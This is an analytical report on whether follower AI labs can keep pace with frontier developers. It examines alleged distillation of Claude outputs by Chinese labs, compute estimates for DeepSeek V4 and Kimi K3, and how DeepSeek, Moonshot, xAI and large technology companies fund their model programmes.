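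On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models without permission. The gu-log blog post *Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) gives the alleged total as 16 million exchanges, and Epoch AI attributes at least 10 million of these to MiniMax. By July, Anthropic had made similar accusations against Z.ai and Alibaba.

Anthropic made these counts itself, and it competes with all five companies. Other evidence is suggestive at best. Some Chinese models' answers identify them as Claude. Brand attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's answers, though a model could also pick it up from web pages that quote Claude. Analysts who compare the words and phrases that models tend to use have inferred that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Ho is unsure how far to trust the technique,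 and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on text from DeepSeek's.

If the allegation is true, the exchanges contained enough data to meaningfully improve a model's post-training, in Lambert's judgment. Lambert assumed about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, 10 million exchanges contain 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its Qwen students.

It would also have been cheap. Claude Fable 5, a more recent and expensive model, costs $50 per million output tokens. Even at that price, 100 billion tokens would cost $5 million, less than 1% of what MiniMax now spends on research and development in a year. A follower therefore gains far more from access to a strong teacher than the teacher's owner earns from selling it.

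### Where distillation stops helping

A student model can be too small to reproduce its teacher's abilities, as the Qwen results show. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. Students may also do better on benchmarks than in practice, because developers choose the training questions with particular tests in mind.

Reinforcement learning also limits how much followers save through distillation. Distillation supplies examples for fine-tuning, but Lambert and Brand argue that models now gain most of their strongest abilities in the reinforcement learning that follows. A follower has to build its own tasks, software environments and grading systems for that stage, and pay for the compute. Distillation can give a model a useful start in a new kind of work, which Lambert thinks saves a few months. He believes distillation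 has become less important as developers shift their effort to reinforcement learning.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, argues instead that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a follower can use a leader's model to grade its own model's attempts. Lambert replies that a large run may include 20 to 40 million attempts, so grading them all with a leading model would be extremely expensive and probably too slow. DeepSeek's practice fits Lambert's account. On tasks that a program can't check, V4 graded its own attempts against written criteria, and DeepSeek trained it to grade better at the same time.

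Even in fine-tuning, a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. According to Lambert, researchers built the best open collection of reasoning examples with QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model. Many people have tried and failed to improve on it with stronger teachers, and nobody knows why. One possibility is that a student learns well only from examples that resemble its earlier training.

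Leaders can also keep their best models from followers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and Brand expects more of the frontier to become inaccessible. They can restrict single skills too. Fable, for example, refuses many hacking tasks. Some testers quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On Kimi K3* found K3 surprisingly weak at hacking. One suggested that safeguards make hacking skills hard to distil, but thought it more likely that open-weight models reason less well.

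### How much compute went into DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 three months after Ho's essay, and many people took it as proof that a small laboratory could overcome a lack of compute. The six-operations rule gives a rough estimate of the compute the recent Chinese models needed. *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* give the numbers of parameters in use and training tokens. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) puts K3's parameters in use at 104 billion, about twice what outsiders had guessed at the launch. The table's range for K3 assumes that it was trained on at least as many tokens as K2 and at most as many as V4-Pro.

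| Model | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15.5 to 33 trillion (assumed) | 1.0 to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

At V3's cost per FLOP, pre-training would have cost about $16 million for V4-Pro and $16 million to $33 million for K3. These sums cover only the final pre-training runs.

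V4-Pro allows a rough check on Ho's estimate. Its pre-training took about a seventh of the compute in Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 came out more than eight months before V4-Pro. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro did better on standard reasoning tests than GPT-5.2, a later model than GPT-5, and was three to six months behind the frontier. If efficiency improves threefold a year, eight months of progress account for a factor of about two. The remaining saving, roughly threefold, would come from DeepSeek's own inventions and whatever it learned from others. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the eight months account for almost all of the saving. V4-Pro was further behind in other fields, and on AISI's simulated company network it did worse than a Claude model that was seven months older and not the best of its time.

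K3's headline number was a 2.5-fold improvement in "scaling efficiency" over K2, which Moonshot announced in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), its launch statement. This means that K3's methods need about 40% of the compute that K2's would need for the same result. Moonshot credits several changes:

- Three of every four attention layers keep a running memory of fixed size. They don't compare each token with every earlier one, so the cost of reading a long text grows much more slowly.
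- Each layer can draw selectively on the results of earlier layers, which standard designs simply add together.
- The model has 896 specialised components, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for any one token.
- Moonshot improved the training data and procedures.

*Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that the selective links between layers cut training compute by 20% in earlier experiments, a 1.25-fold gain in efficiency. If the gains multiply, the other changes together contributed a twofold gain.

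The improvement is real but not unusually fast. Moonshot released K2 and K3 about a year apart, and estimates of the yearly efficiency gain in pre-training range from 1.6-fold to 2.8-fold. Leaders presumably improved over the same year, so the figure doesn't show that Moonshot narrowed the gap by improving its methods faster than they did. If the assumed range of tokens is right, K3 also used three to seven times as much pre-training compute as K2. In that case, more compute contributed more to K3 than better methods did, which suggests that Moonshot still has to pay for large increases in compute.

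### How much distillation explains K3

At launch, K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 (60) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and well ahead of the next open-weight model, GLM-5.2 (51). It also ranked first on a leaderboard where developers compare websites that models built. Moonshot AI acknowledged that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice the difference.

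Several people concluded that distillation could not account for this. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. In the same article, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says that a small and very talented team, strong research and good data made up for much of the compute deficit. Lambert thinks that distillation from closed American models contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He and Brand argue that if distillation were enough, any laboratory could match K3 by training on its outputs, which they don't expect to happen.

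Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggests that K3 might reflect the power of American technology, citing Anthropic's accusations and smuggled chips. thezvi writes that distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, is clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it.

The dates suggest that Fable played a limited role. Anthropic released it only 37 days before K3 came out, which may be long enough to collect answers and fine-tune on them, but hardly long enough to pre-train a model of K3's size. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind the frontier, and thezvi thinks that its post-training was closer, partly because of distillation. This pattern would appear if Moonshot used American models mainly in the later stages, but also if it were simply good at post-training. To settle the question,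 a laboratory could train the same base model twice, once on a leader's answers and once on those of a weaker open model, and compare the results. Brand doubts that any laboratory will publish such an experiment, since it would have to reveal how it obtained the data.

Ho concluded in April that distillation probably makes followers several times as efficient, but that all three routes together probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. K3 doesn't contradict this, because Ho was asking whether followers could compete at the frontier itself, and K3 was four to five months behind it on Epoch's index. Staying within that distance requires a much smaller saving, about 2.5-fold to 3.7-fold after accounting for followers' greater concentration on research. Distillation and copying could plausibly provide that together.

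These savings explain less of Z.ai's record. The $30 billion assumed for a leader is about 48 times Z.ai's research and development budget. With a lag of six months and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, waiting accounts for a factor of three, which leaves 16. Even if distillation and copying cut costs fivefold, another factor of three has to come from lower salaries, fewer products, computing missing from the accounts, or a true lag longer than six months. A new entrant that paid American salaries and wanted a full range of products would need considerably more than Z.ai's $630 million a year, even with the same access to the leaders' models.

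## What self-funding means, tested on founder-financed laboratories

Z.ai pays for most of its research, about $630 million a year, with investors' money. The third premise of the capital argument is that many others could raise that much by themselves. Whether they could depends on what counts as their own money.

An actor self-funds an AI programme over a given period if it can make every payment in that period from its own earnings, savings or taxes, without new money from outside investors or lenders. A promise of money also counts as outside help if the programme would stop without it. For someone who has savings and also earns something from the programme, the test is:

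years of cover = spendable cash ÷ (yearly payments − yearly revenue)

Payments include the full price of chips in the year of purchase. Spendable cash leaves out shares and property until the owner sells them.

### Hard cases

| Arrangement | Is the laboratory self-funded? | What a downturn could do |
|---|---|---|
| A parent company pays the bills | Yes, as part of the parent's group, if the parent uses its own profits | The parent may cut the subsidy to protect its main business |
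| The founder borrows against shares | No, a lender supplies the cash | The lender may demand repayment when the shares fall |
| An investor pays in cloud credits | No, the laboratory sells ownership for computing | The laboratory may get no more credits when these run out |
| A chip supplier guarantees a lease or loan | No, if the deal would have failed without the guarantee | The supplier may stop giving guarantees |
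| A state fund buys voting shares | No, though the state itself is self-funding | The state may continue to pay, and gain influence |

A parent company doesn't always own all the money it manages. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, can spend its fees and its share of trading profits on AI, but the money it invests for clients belongs to them.

Borrowing against shares works well until prices fall. Suppose a founder with $10 billion of shares borrows $3 billion, and the lender caps the loan at half of the shares' value. If the shares lose 40%, they are worth $6 billion and the loan has reached the cap. Any further fall forces the founder to repay part of the loan or sell shares at a low price.

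A supplier's guarantee is easy to overlook because the supplier pays nothing at first. A chip company promises to pay the rent on a data centre if the laboratory can't. The laboratory may pay every bill itself, but the data centre's owner signed the lease because it trusted the chip company to cover the rent if needed.

### Paying once and paying every year

A founder who could pay for everything may still want investors, to share the risk or to put a market price on employees' shares. Another founder may refuse investors and run a smaller programme instead. So whether a laboratory has outside shareholders doesn't prove whether it needed outside money.

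A single large payment also shows little about how long someone can keep paying. The table shows the cumulative cost, before any revenue, of a programme that starts at Z.ai's $630 million a year.

| Yearly growth in cost | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.9 billion | $3.2 billion |
| One third, as at Z.ai recently | $2.6 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Threefold, like the leaders' budgets | $8.2 billion | $76 billion |

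Depending on the growth rate, the total varies about fourfold over three years and 24-fold over five. Someone who can afford to start may therefore be unable to keep paying.

### How DeepSeek's funding changed

For its first three years, DeepSeek was the clearest case of a self-funded laboratory. It relied entirely on the personal wealth of its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, according to The Information. Liang had refused outside money for years (Lazarus, 2026, *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*).

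In June 2026 DeepSeek raised just over 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, in its first outside round. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, got no votes and agreed not to sell for five years. The one exception was a state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and has voting rights.

Liang was the largest contributor to the round, which many people had expected another state fund to lead. He put in about 20 billion yuan "out of his own pocket", as Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The internet company Tencent paid about 10 billion, the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, and the state-backed AI fund just under 1 billion. Outsiders supplied about 31 billion yuan ($4.6 billion) in total.

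Talks on a second round began within weeks. In July, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending the deal, partly because Liang was frustrated that his remarks at an investor meeting had spread online, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The talks resumed, and the round closed in October at about twice its original target.

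| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Liang | About 20 billion | Almost nothing |
| Tencent | About 10 billion | 10 billion |
| CATL and its chairman | About 5 billion | 10 billion |
| State investors' share | 2% | 27% |
| Company's value afterwards | Over 350 billion yuan ($52 billion) | About 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) |

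The first valuation became public because a luggage maker had to tell its shareholders about a subsidiary's indirect investment in DeepSeek, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). The second comes from Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), which cites company records showing that the new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek.

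Liang kept control throughout. Huxiu's *The DeepSeek Paradox* (2026), an essay that draws on press reports, put his economic stake at 84% after June. The October round would have reduced that to about 70% if nothing else changed. The October investors have no votes either, according to Guo's *DeepSeek's Second Funding Round Closes: Who Are the 31 Investors?* (2026). They include state-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom, so the state's larger share of the money brought it no votes.

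### Why Liang took outside money

Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told The Information that Anthropic's April preview of Mythos changed his mind. He concluded that matching such models would take far more data and compute than DeepSeek could pay for, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek's $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China's AI cash surge* (2026).

Liang argued for more compute at a meeting with investors in May. Li and Wen (2026) published extracts in *What Did Liang Wenfeng Discuss in a Closed Meeting of 3 Hours 44 Minutes?*, after an investor in DeepSeek confirmed that the transcript was genuine. Liang said that DeepSeek couldn't train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. He estimated that training alone would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with more needed for research.

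Chinese prices help explain why 50 billion yuan was too little. Zhidongxi's *Details of Liang Wenfeng's 100-Billion-Yuan Funding Revealed* (2026), a summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, reports that the price of a server with eight B300s, a similar chip, rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of the second round. That is more than five times the price in most countries. At these prices, 50,000 chips cost 94 billion to 119 billion yuan. Elsewhere they would cost less than 24 billion, not much more than Liang alone put into the first round.

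Liang once said that the US bans on chip shipments were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. By 2026 the bans had also made money a problem, because chips were available in China at a price that even a billionaire would struggle to pay. An analyst quoted by Semafor argued that DeepSeek's limited access to American hardware made trying to match its US rivals' budgets pointless.

The third reason was to retain staff. Liang told the investors that keeping the team together was the one interest he would not compromise on (Liu, 2026, *Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Investor Talk Leaks*). Employees received share options with the first round, and Liang said this had greatly reduced the risk of their leaving. Options are easier to value once outsiders have paid a known price for the shares, which doesn't happen when the founder provides all the money.

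The staff motive would also explain why the plan started so small. In April the press reported a planned raise of at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. Liang was then worth about $16.7 billion, so he probably didn't need outsiders for that amount, but a raise of that size would have been enough to set a price for the shares. The final sum was about 25 times as large, which fits the later emphasis on compute.

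### Whether DeepSeek needed the money

Either Liang's own resources had stopped being enough, or he welcomed outside money without needing it.

The amounts raised are the first evidence that DeepSeek needed outside money. Over the two rounds, outsiders paid in about 136 billion yuan ($20 billion), more than Liang's entire fortune before the first round. If DeepSeek really intended to spend that much on chips, he could not have paid for them alone. The doubling of the second round also suggests need. Zhidongxi attributes it to the rising price of chips and the wish to hold reserves in case an AI bubble burst. A founder who could always cover the bills himself would have less reason to raise those reserves from others.

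DeepSeek's reported losses, however, were small. It lost 935 million yuan in 2025 and 715 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. At the 2026 rate, the 20 billion yuan that Liang contributed in June would cover 16 years of losses.

This comparison makes self-funding look easier than it was, because a company can spend more cash in a year than it reports as a loss. If DeepSeek bought servers for 10 billion yuan and spread the cost over five years, it would report an expense of only 2 billion in the first year, but Liang would have had to find the whole 10 billion. High-Flyer may also have paid for chips that DeepSeek used.

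In an unverified transcript of the May meeting, which Huxiu published as *A Record of Liang Wenfeng's Talk, from a WeChat Group* (2026), Liang says yearly revenue of $1 billion would cover research and all other costs. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that DeepSeek reached that rate in September 2026, a month before the second round closed. If both figures are right, DeepSeek could by then have funded its existing programme from its own sales.

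They also give a rough check on the minimum budget. DeepSeek's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was 45% overall and 83% on sales of access to its models through software. At those margins, $1 billion in revenue would leave $450 million to $830 million for research and everything else. Z.ai's $630 million is near the middle of that range.

Liang acted like a founder who did not urgently need outside money. He offered investors no votes, required a five-year lock-up, and suspended the second round out of annoyance. One investor Liu interviewed admired DeepSeek's technology but declined to take part because the company had disclosed too little about how it would make money or how investors could sell their stakes. A company running out of cash would have struggled to insist on such terms.

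The two explanations fit different goals. Liang could probably have kept paying for a laboratory of DeepSeek's existing size, but probably not for an attempt to match Mythos at Chinese chip prices. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier. For the capital argument, it is enough that Liang could fund the existing laboratory, provided that this would have kept DeepSeek within a few months of the leaders. If the cost of keeping pace triples every year, a laboratory of that size would soon have fallen further behind.

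Guo reports that DeepSeek has hired a bank to prepare a share listing in Shanghai, which may soon provide better evidence. A prospectus should include past accounts, which could show how much cash DeepSeek spent on chips before June 2026 and whether Liang, High-Flyer or a lender supplied it. Delayed orders or cancelled training runs in early 2026 would suggest that Liang's money had run short. If most of the new money is still unspent a year after the second round, DeepSeek probably raised it as a reserve.

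### Moonshot and xAI

Moonshot has depended on investors throughout, and they have become much more generous.

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $700 million | $10 billion |
| July 2026 | Over $3.5 billion | $35 billion |

After the December round, Moonshot held more than 10 billion yuan in cash, about $1.4 billion, and planned to spend the new money on chips to train K3, according to TechNode. K3 then helped Moonshot raise money for later models. *Moonshot AI's Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion* (Lv, 2026) attributes investors' enthusiasm in July largely to K3's popularity in Silicon Valley. Those investors paid $3.5 billion for about a tenth of the company.

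With K3, Moonshot was four to five months behind the frontier on Epoch's index, so relying on investors didn't keep it from following closely while money was plentiful. If investors had disappeared, its $1.4 billion cash reserve would have lasted a little over two years at Z.ai's rate of spending, and longer with revenue. But the American and Chinese governments had already narrowed its choice of investors. The United States had barred its own investors from backing Chinese AI companies since January 2025, and in April 2026 China's planning agency told Moonshot not to accept American capital without permission, according to Lazarus.

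xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was far richer than DeepSeek's, but the company still relied on outside money. It announced $6 billion rounds in May and December 2024, raised $10 billion in mid-2025, half of it debt, and announced a $20 billion round in January 2026. The announcements don't list Musk's contribution to this $42 billion.

Some of xAI's funding came from companies that Musk runs, which makes his own share harder to define. SpaceX, his rocket company, reportedly invested $2 billion in xAI in 2025 and bought it outright in February 2026. Musk owned roughly 40% of SpaceX, so about $800 million of its investment was in effect his own. SpaceX's other shareholders paid the rest, whether or not they wanted to invest in xAI.

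Musk could have paid for a programme like Z.ai's himself. In 2022, the year he bought Twitter, he sold about $23 billion of Tesla shares, enough to cover $630 million a year for more than three decades. But xAI was trying to lead and built some of the largest clusters of chips in the world, so its dependence on outside money is weak evidence of what a follower needs.

### How many individuals could pay

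Liang's fortune shows why rankings of the rich are a poor guide to who can fund a laboratory. Fan and Li report that his net worth rose from $16.7 billion to $36 billion after DeepSeek's first round, even though he spent 20 billion yuan in cash on it. The gain came from the higher price of his DeepSeek shares. To pay DeepSeek's bills with those shares, he would have to sell them or borrow against them, and either way the cash would come from outsiders.

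His contribution to the first round, about $2.9 billion, is better evidence of what a very rich person can spend. If he borrowed none of the money, it was about 18% of his fortune at the time. Because this is only one case, the estimates below use a range and assume that a billionaire can turn 10% to 20% of a fortune into cash for such a project. Founders whose wealth is nearly all in one company may raise less, because large sales push down the share price.

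Forbes counted 3,028 billionaires in 2025, of whom 15 had at least $100 billion. The number of very rich people usually falls in a regular way as the threshold rises, and a curve through these two points gives:

number of people with at least W billion dollars ≈ 3,028 × W^(−1.15)

The next table applies this to five years of spending, without counting any revenue.

| Programme | Cash needed | Fortune needed | People who could pay |
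|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's budget, no growth | $3.2 billion | $16 billion to $32 billion | About 55 to 125 |
| Z.ai's budget, growing by a third a year | $6.1 billion | $30 billion to $61 billion | About 25 to 60 |
| $3.3 billion a year, no growth | $16.5 billion | $83 billion to $165 billion | Fewer than 20 |
| Z.ai's budget, tripling every year | $76 billion | $380 billion to $760 billion | None in 2025 |

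The third row uses the high estimate for staying one year behind without learning from the leaders' models or methods. That estimate may be more accurate for a newcomer, who would have to build a team and pay for the kinds of mistakes Z.ai made years ago. Fortunes have grown since 2025, which would add some names to every row. Revenue would reduce the cash needed.

A few dozen people could probably pay for a lean follower for five years if its costs grew slowly, but far fewer would probably try. Many of the richest people owe their wealth to large technology companies that already develop AI, such as Meta, Google and Amazon, so counting them as separate funders would count some of the same money twice. Most of the others would first have to recruit scarce researchers and find enough chips.

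## Which large companies and governments can pay from their own resources

The largest technology companies have far more cash than any billionaire can raise. Amazon's businesses generated $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026, enough for more than 260 programmes the size of Z.ai's. Its third-quarter results show that it invested $42.4 billion more than that over the same year (Amazon, 2026). The cash Amazon generates therefore looks sufficient to pay for almost any model programme, but its existing investment leaves none of that cash for anything more.

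### A test for each actor

Operating cash flow is the cash that a business generates before investment spending, and free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. The test used here compares operating cash flow with what a follower has to spend:

cover = yearly operating cash flow ÷ yearly programme cost

A cover of 10 means the programme would take a tenth of a company's operating cash flow, or a tenth of a government's realistic public budget for AI. A cover just above 1 is too low in practice, because a company also has to replace old equipment, pay interest and keep its main business competitive. Ten is a reasonable threshold for a company that could pay without much strain, though any threshold is a matter of judgement.

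A company that already develops models has paid its researchers and any rented computing before its operating cash flow is calculated, so the test counts those costs twice and understates its ability to pay. Paying employees in shares makes the test overstate that ability, because it uses no cash. Alphabet's operating cash flow for the third quarter of 2026 would have been a fifth lower if it had paid cash instead of shares.

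The timing of payments also affects how much cash a company has in a given quarter. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) shows that Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13% in that quarter even though its operating income rose 30%. Inventory, taxes, unpaid customer bills and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion. A full year's figures smooth out some of these swings.

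The table uses three of the programme costs estimated earlier. A follower that can learn from the leaders may need only $0.9 billion a year to stay four months behind them. Without such learning, staying a year behind costs about $3.3 billion, and staying four months behind costs about $14 billion.

| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Cover at $0.9 billion | Cover at $3.3 billion | Cover at $14 billion |
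|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Year to September 2026 | $180 billion | 199 | 54 | 13 |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | $168 billion | 187 | 51 | 12 |
| Microsoft | October to December 2025, times four | $143 billion | 159 | 43 | 10 |
| Meta | Year to September 2026 | $133 billion | 148 | 40 | 9.5 |
| ByteDance | 2025 (profit) | $50 billion | 56 | 15 | 3.6 |
| Tencent | 2024 | $36 billion | 40 | 11 | 2.6 |
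| Alibaba | Year to March 2025 | $23 billion | 25 | 6.8 | 1.6 |

Some of the cash flows are estimates. Alphabet's is its capital expenditure of $159.8 billion over four quarters plus its free cash flow of $19.7 billion. Meta reported $36.2 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025, $32.2 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $31.9 billion for the second. For the third quarter, capital expenditure of $34.9 billion and free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion imply another $32.8 billion. Microsoft's figure is based on a single quarter, for which The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026) gives $35.8 billion.

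All four American companies could pay for even the expensive version of a four-month lag with roughly a tenth of their operating cash flow. Meta's example suggests that $14 billion is a sensible figure for such a company. Meta was two months behind the frontier in April 2026, and at $2 per chip-hour, a year of the computing that Epoch AI attributes to its frontier AI group would cost about $17 billion, or 13% of its operating cash flow.

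The Chinese companies pass easily at $0.9 billion, but none of them reaches a cover of 10 at $14 billion.

### When capital expenditure overtakes cash flow

Despite these comfortable ratios, the companies are short of cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI examined the quarterly accounts of the five largest American builders of data centres: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. It fitted exponential trends to the period from the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, to the first quarter of 2026, and found that capital expenditure had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%.

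At those rates, capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow rises by 38% a year, so:

years until the lines cross = ln(operating cash flow ÷ capital expenditure) ÷ ln(1.70 ÷ 1.23)

A company that invests 60% of its operating cash flow would be investing all of it in about 1.6 years. For the five companies together, Epoch AI put the date around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend up to five quarters earlier moves the date by about a quarter in either direction, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter. The calculation only extends past trends, so it doesn't account for any additional cash that new data centres might bring in.

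| Company | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trends | What the accounts have shown since |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already past | Capital expenditure was 174% of operating cash flow in the year to May 2026 |
| Amazon | About mid-2026 | Free cash flow was −$42.4 billion in the year to September 2026 |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Free cash flow was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and −$9.1 billion in the third |
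| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Free cash flow was −$2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Free cash flow was still positive in the third quarter of 2026 |

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative three quarters earlier than the trend implied, and Meta's four quarters earlier. But a single quarter can mislead, and over the year to September Alphabet still had $19.7 billion left after capital expenditure and Meta about $25 billion.

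Microsoft looks stronger partly because it relies more on finance leases, which take little cash at signing, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026). Its investment has also grown more slowly. Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency, reports that Microsoft's capital expenditure including leases rose 30% in the third quarter, to $45.2 billion, while Alphabet's more than doubled. About three-quarters of Microsoft's spending went on short-lived equipment such as chips, compared with half in the same quarter a year earlier.

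Alphabet is selling shares to cover part of the difference. In June 2026 it arranged to sell $84.75 billion of shares, which FactSet calls the largest such deal by a listed company. Of this, $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI investment, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. The other $40 billion would be sold gradually, mainly to cover the taxes due when employees receive shares. That also helps pay for data centres, because Alphabet would otherwise have used its own cash for the taxes.

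In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from shares, more than four times its shortfall, and bought back no shares. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company expects capital expenditure to rise from about $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. If its operating cash flow grows by 23%, to about $220 billion, it will need about $80 billion from savings or outside funding in 2027.

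Meta had more than $82 billion in cash and securities at the start of autumn, according to Phillips's *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (2026). At Z.ai's rate of spending, that would last 130 years. But some of this money is in effect borrowed, since Meta's long-term debt grew from $59 billion in December 2025 to $84 billion in June 2026, while its cash and securities stayed at about $81 billion to $82 billion throughout the year. Meta is also creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) cites a filing in which Meta says it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

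FactSet found that the five companies' combined new debt rose from 9% of their capital expenditure in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the year to mid-2026. They had also signed about $820 billion of leases, mostly for data centres, that did not yet appear as liabilities on their balance sheets. So these companies no longer fund their data centres entirely from their own resources, but they are not close to insolvency. Four of them have total debt of no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The fifth, Oracle, has much more debt relative to its earnings, and its credit rating is one step above junk. Oracle is not in the table of cover ratios because it builds capacity for OpenAI and others and does not compete to develop leading models itself.

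### Amazon's build-out and the price of a model

A company that can't pay for all its data centres from its own cash may still be able to pay for a follower's programme many times over. The Next Web reports that Amazon had operating cash flow of $148.5 billion but free cash flow of $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, so Amazon invested the other $147.3 billion.

| | Year to March 2026 | Year to September 2026 |
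|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $148.5 billion | $168.3 billion |
| Investment, after sales and incentives | $147.3 billion | $210.7 billion |
| Free cash flow | $1.2 billion | −$42.4 billion |
| Z.ai's budget as a share of operating cash flow | 0.42% | 0.37% |
| A $14 billion programme as a share of operating cash flow | 9.4% | 8.3% |

Amazon's free cash flow would have covered Z.ai's budget almost twice in the year to March, but not at all in the year to September. It fell only because investment grew faster than the cash Amazon's businesses generated. That cash grew by $20 billion between the two periods, so a model programme became easier for Amazon to afford.

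Most of that investment has little to do with staying near the frontier. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon plans capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, including spending on robots and satellites. Most of the money is for Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that Amazon Web Services' sales rose 39% in the third quarter and that customers had signed contracts for another $578 billion of services. Amazon is building data centres on this scale to serve those customers, and a follower can largely avoid that cost.

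In the year to March, Amazon could have started a $14 billion programme without any outside money by investing about 9% less. It could have started a programme of Z.ai's size without cutting anything.

Amazon has promised computing power to customers and ordered the chips to supply it, and breaking those contracts would be expensive. But even if such commitments took 80% of its operating cash flow, the remaining $34 billion would cover a $14 billion programme more than twice. Shareholders may be a more immediate limit. Amazon's shares fell 7% after the October results, partly because investors worried about how fast it was spending cash. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, replied that Amazon could afford the plan and that spending would rise significantly in 2027.

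### How long the cash would last

A cover ratio describes one year. If programme costs rise faster than operating cash flow, the ratio shrinks:

years until the programme takes all operating cash flow = ln(cover) ÷ ln(growth factor of cost ÷ growth factor of cash flow)

The table assumes that operating cash flow grows by 23% a year, Epoch AI's average for the five American companies.

| Starting point | Costs grow by a third a year, as at Z.ai | Costs triple every year, like leaders' budgets |
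|---|---|---|
| Amazon, $0.9 billion programme | About 65 years | 5.9 years |
| Amazon, $14 billion programme | About 31 years | 2.8 years |
| Tencent, $14 billion programme | About 12 years | 1.1 years |

If the cost of keeping pace grows by a third a year, the largest companies can fund a follower effectively indefinitely. If it triples every year, even Amazon could fund the expensive version for less than three years, and the programme would take half of its operating cash flow within two. The leaders would face the same constraint, so their budgets could not keep tripling for long without a large rise in AI revenue.

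### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

China's largest internet companies earn much less than the American ones. In the year to March 2025, Alibaba had operating cash flow of 163.5 billion yuan (about $23 billion) and free cash flow of 73.9 billion yuan. In February 2025 it promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, or about 127 billion a year, which its operating cash flow at the time could have covered.

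A few months later, Alibaba's operating cash flow could no longer cover the $14 billion programme. The company had spent heavily on subsidies to compete in rapid delivery of meals and groceries. From April to September 2025, its operating cash flow was only 30.8 billion yuan, and its free cash flow was minus 40.7 billion. Doubling the half-year operating cash flow gives about $8.6 billion a year, which lowers Alibaba's cover from 25 to about 10 for the cheapest programme, and from 1.6 to 0.6 for the $14 billion one. The cash a parent company can provide therefore depends on how its main business is doing, even when capital markets are calm.

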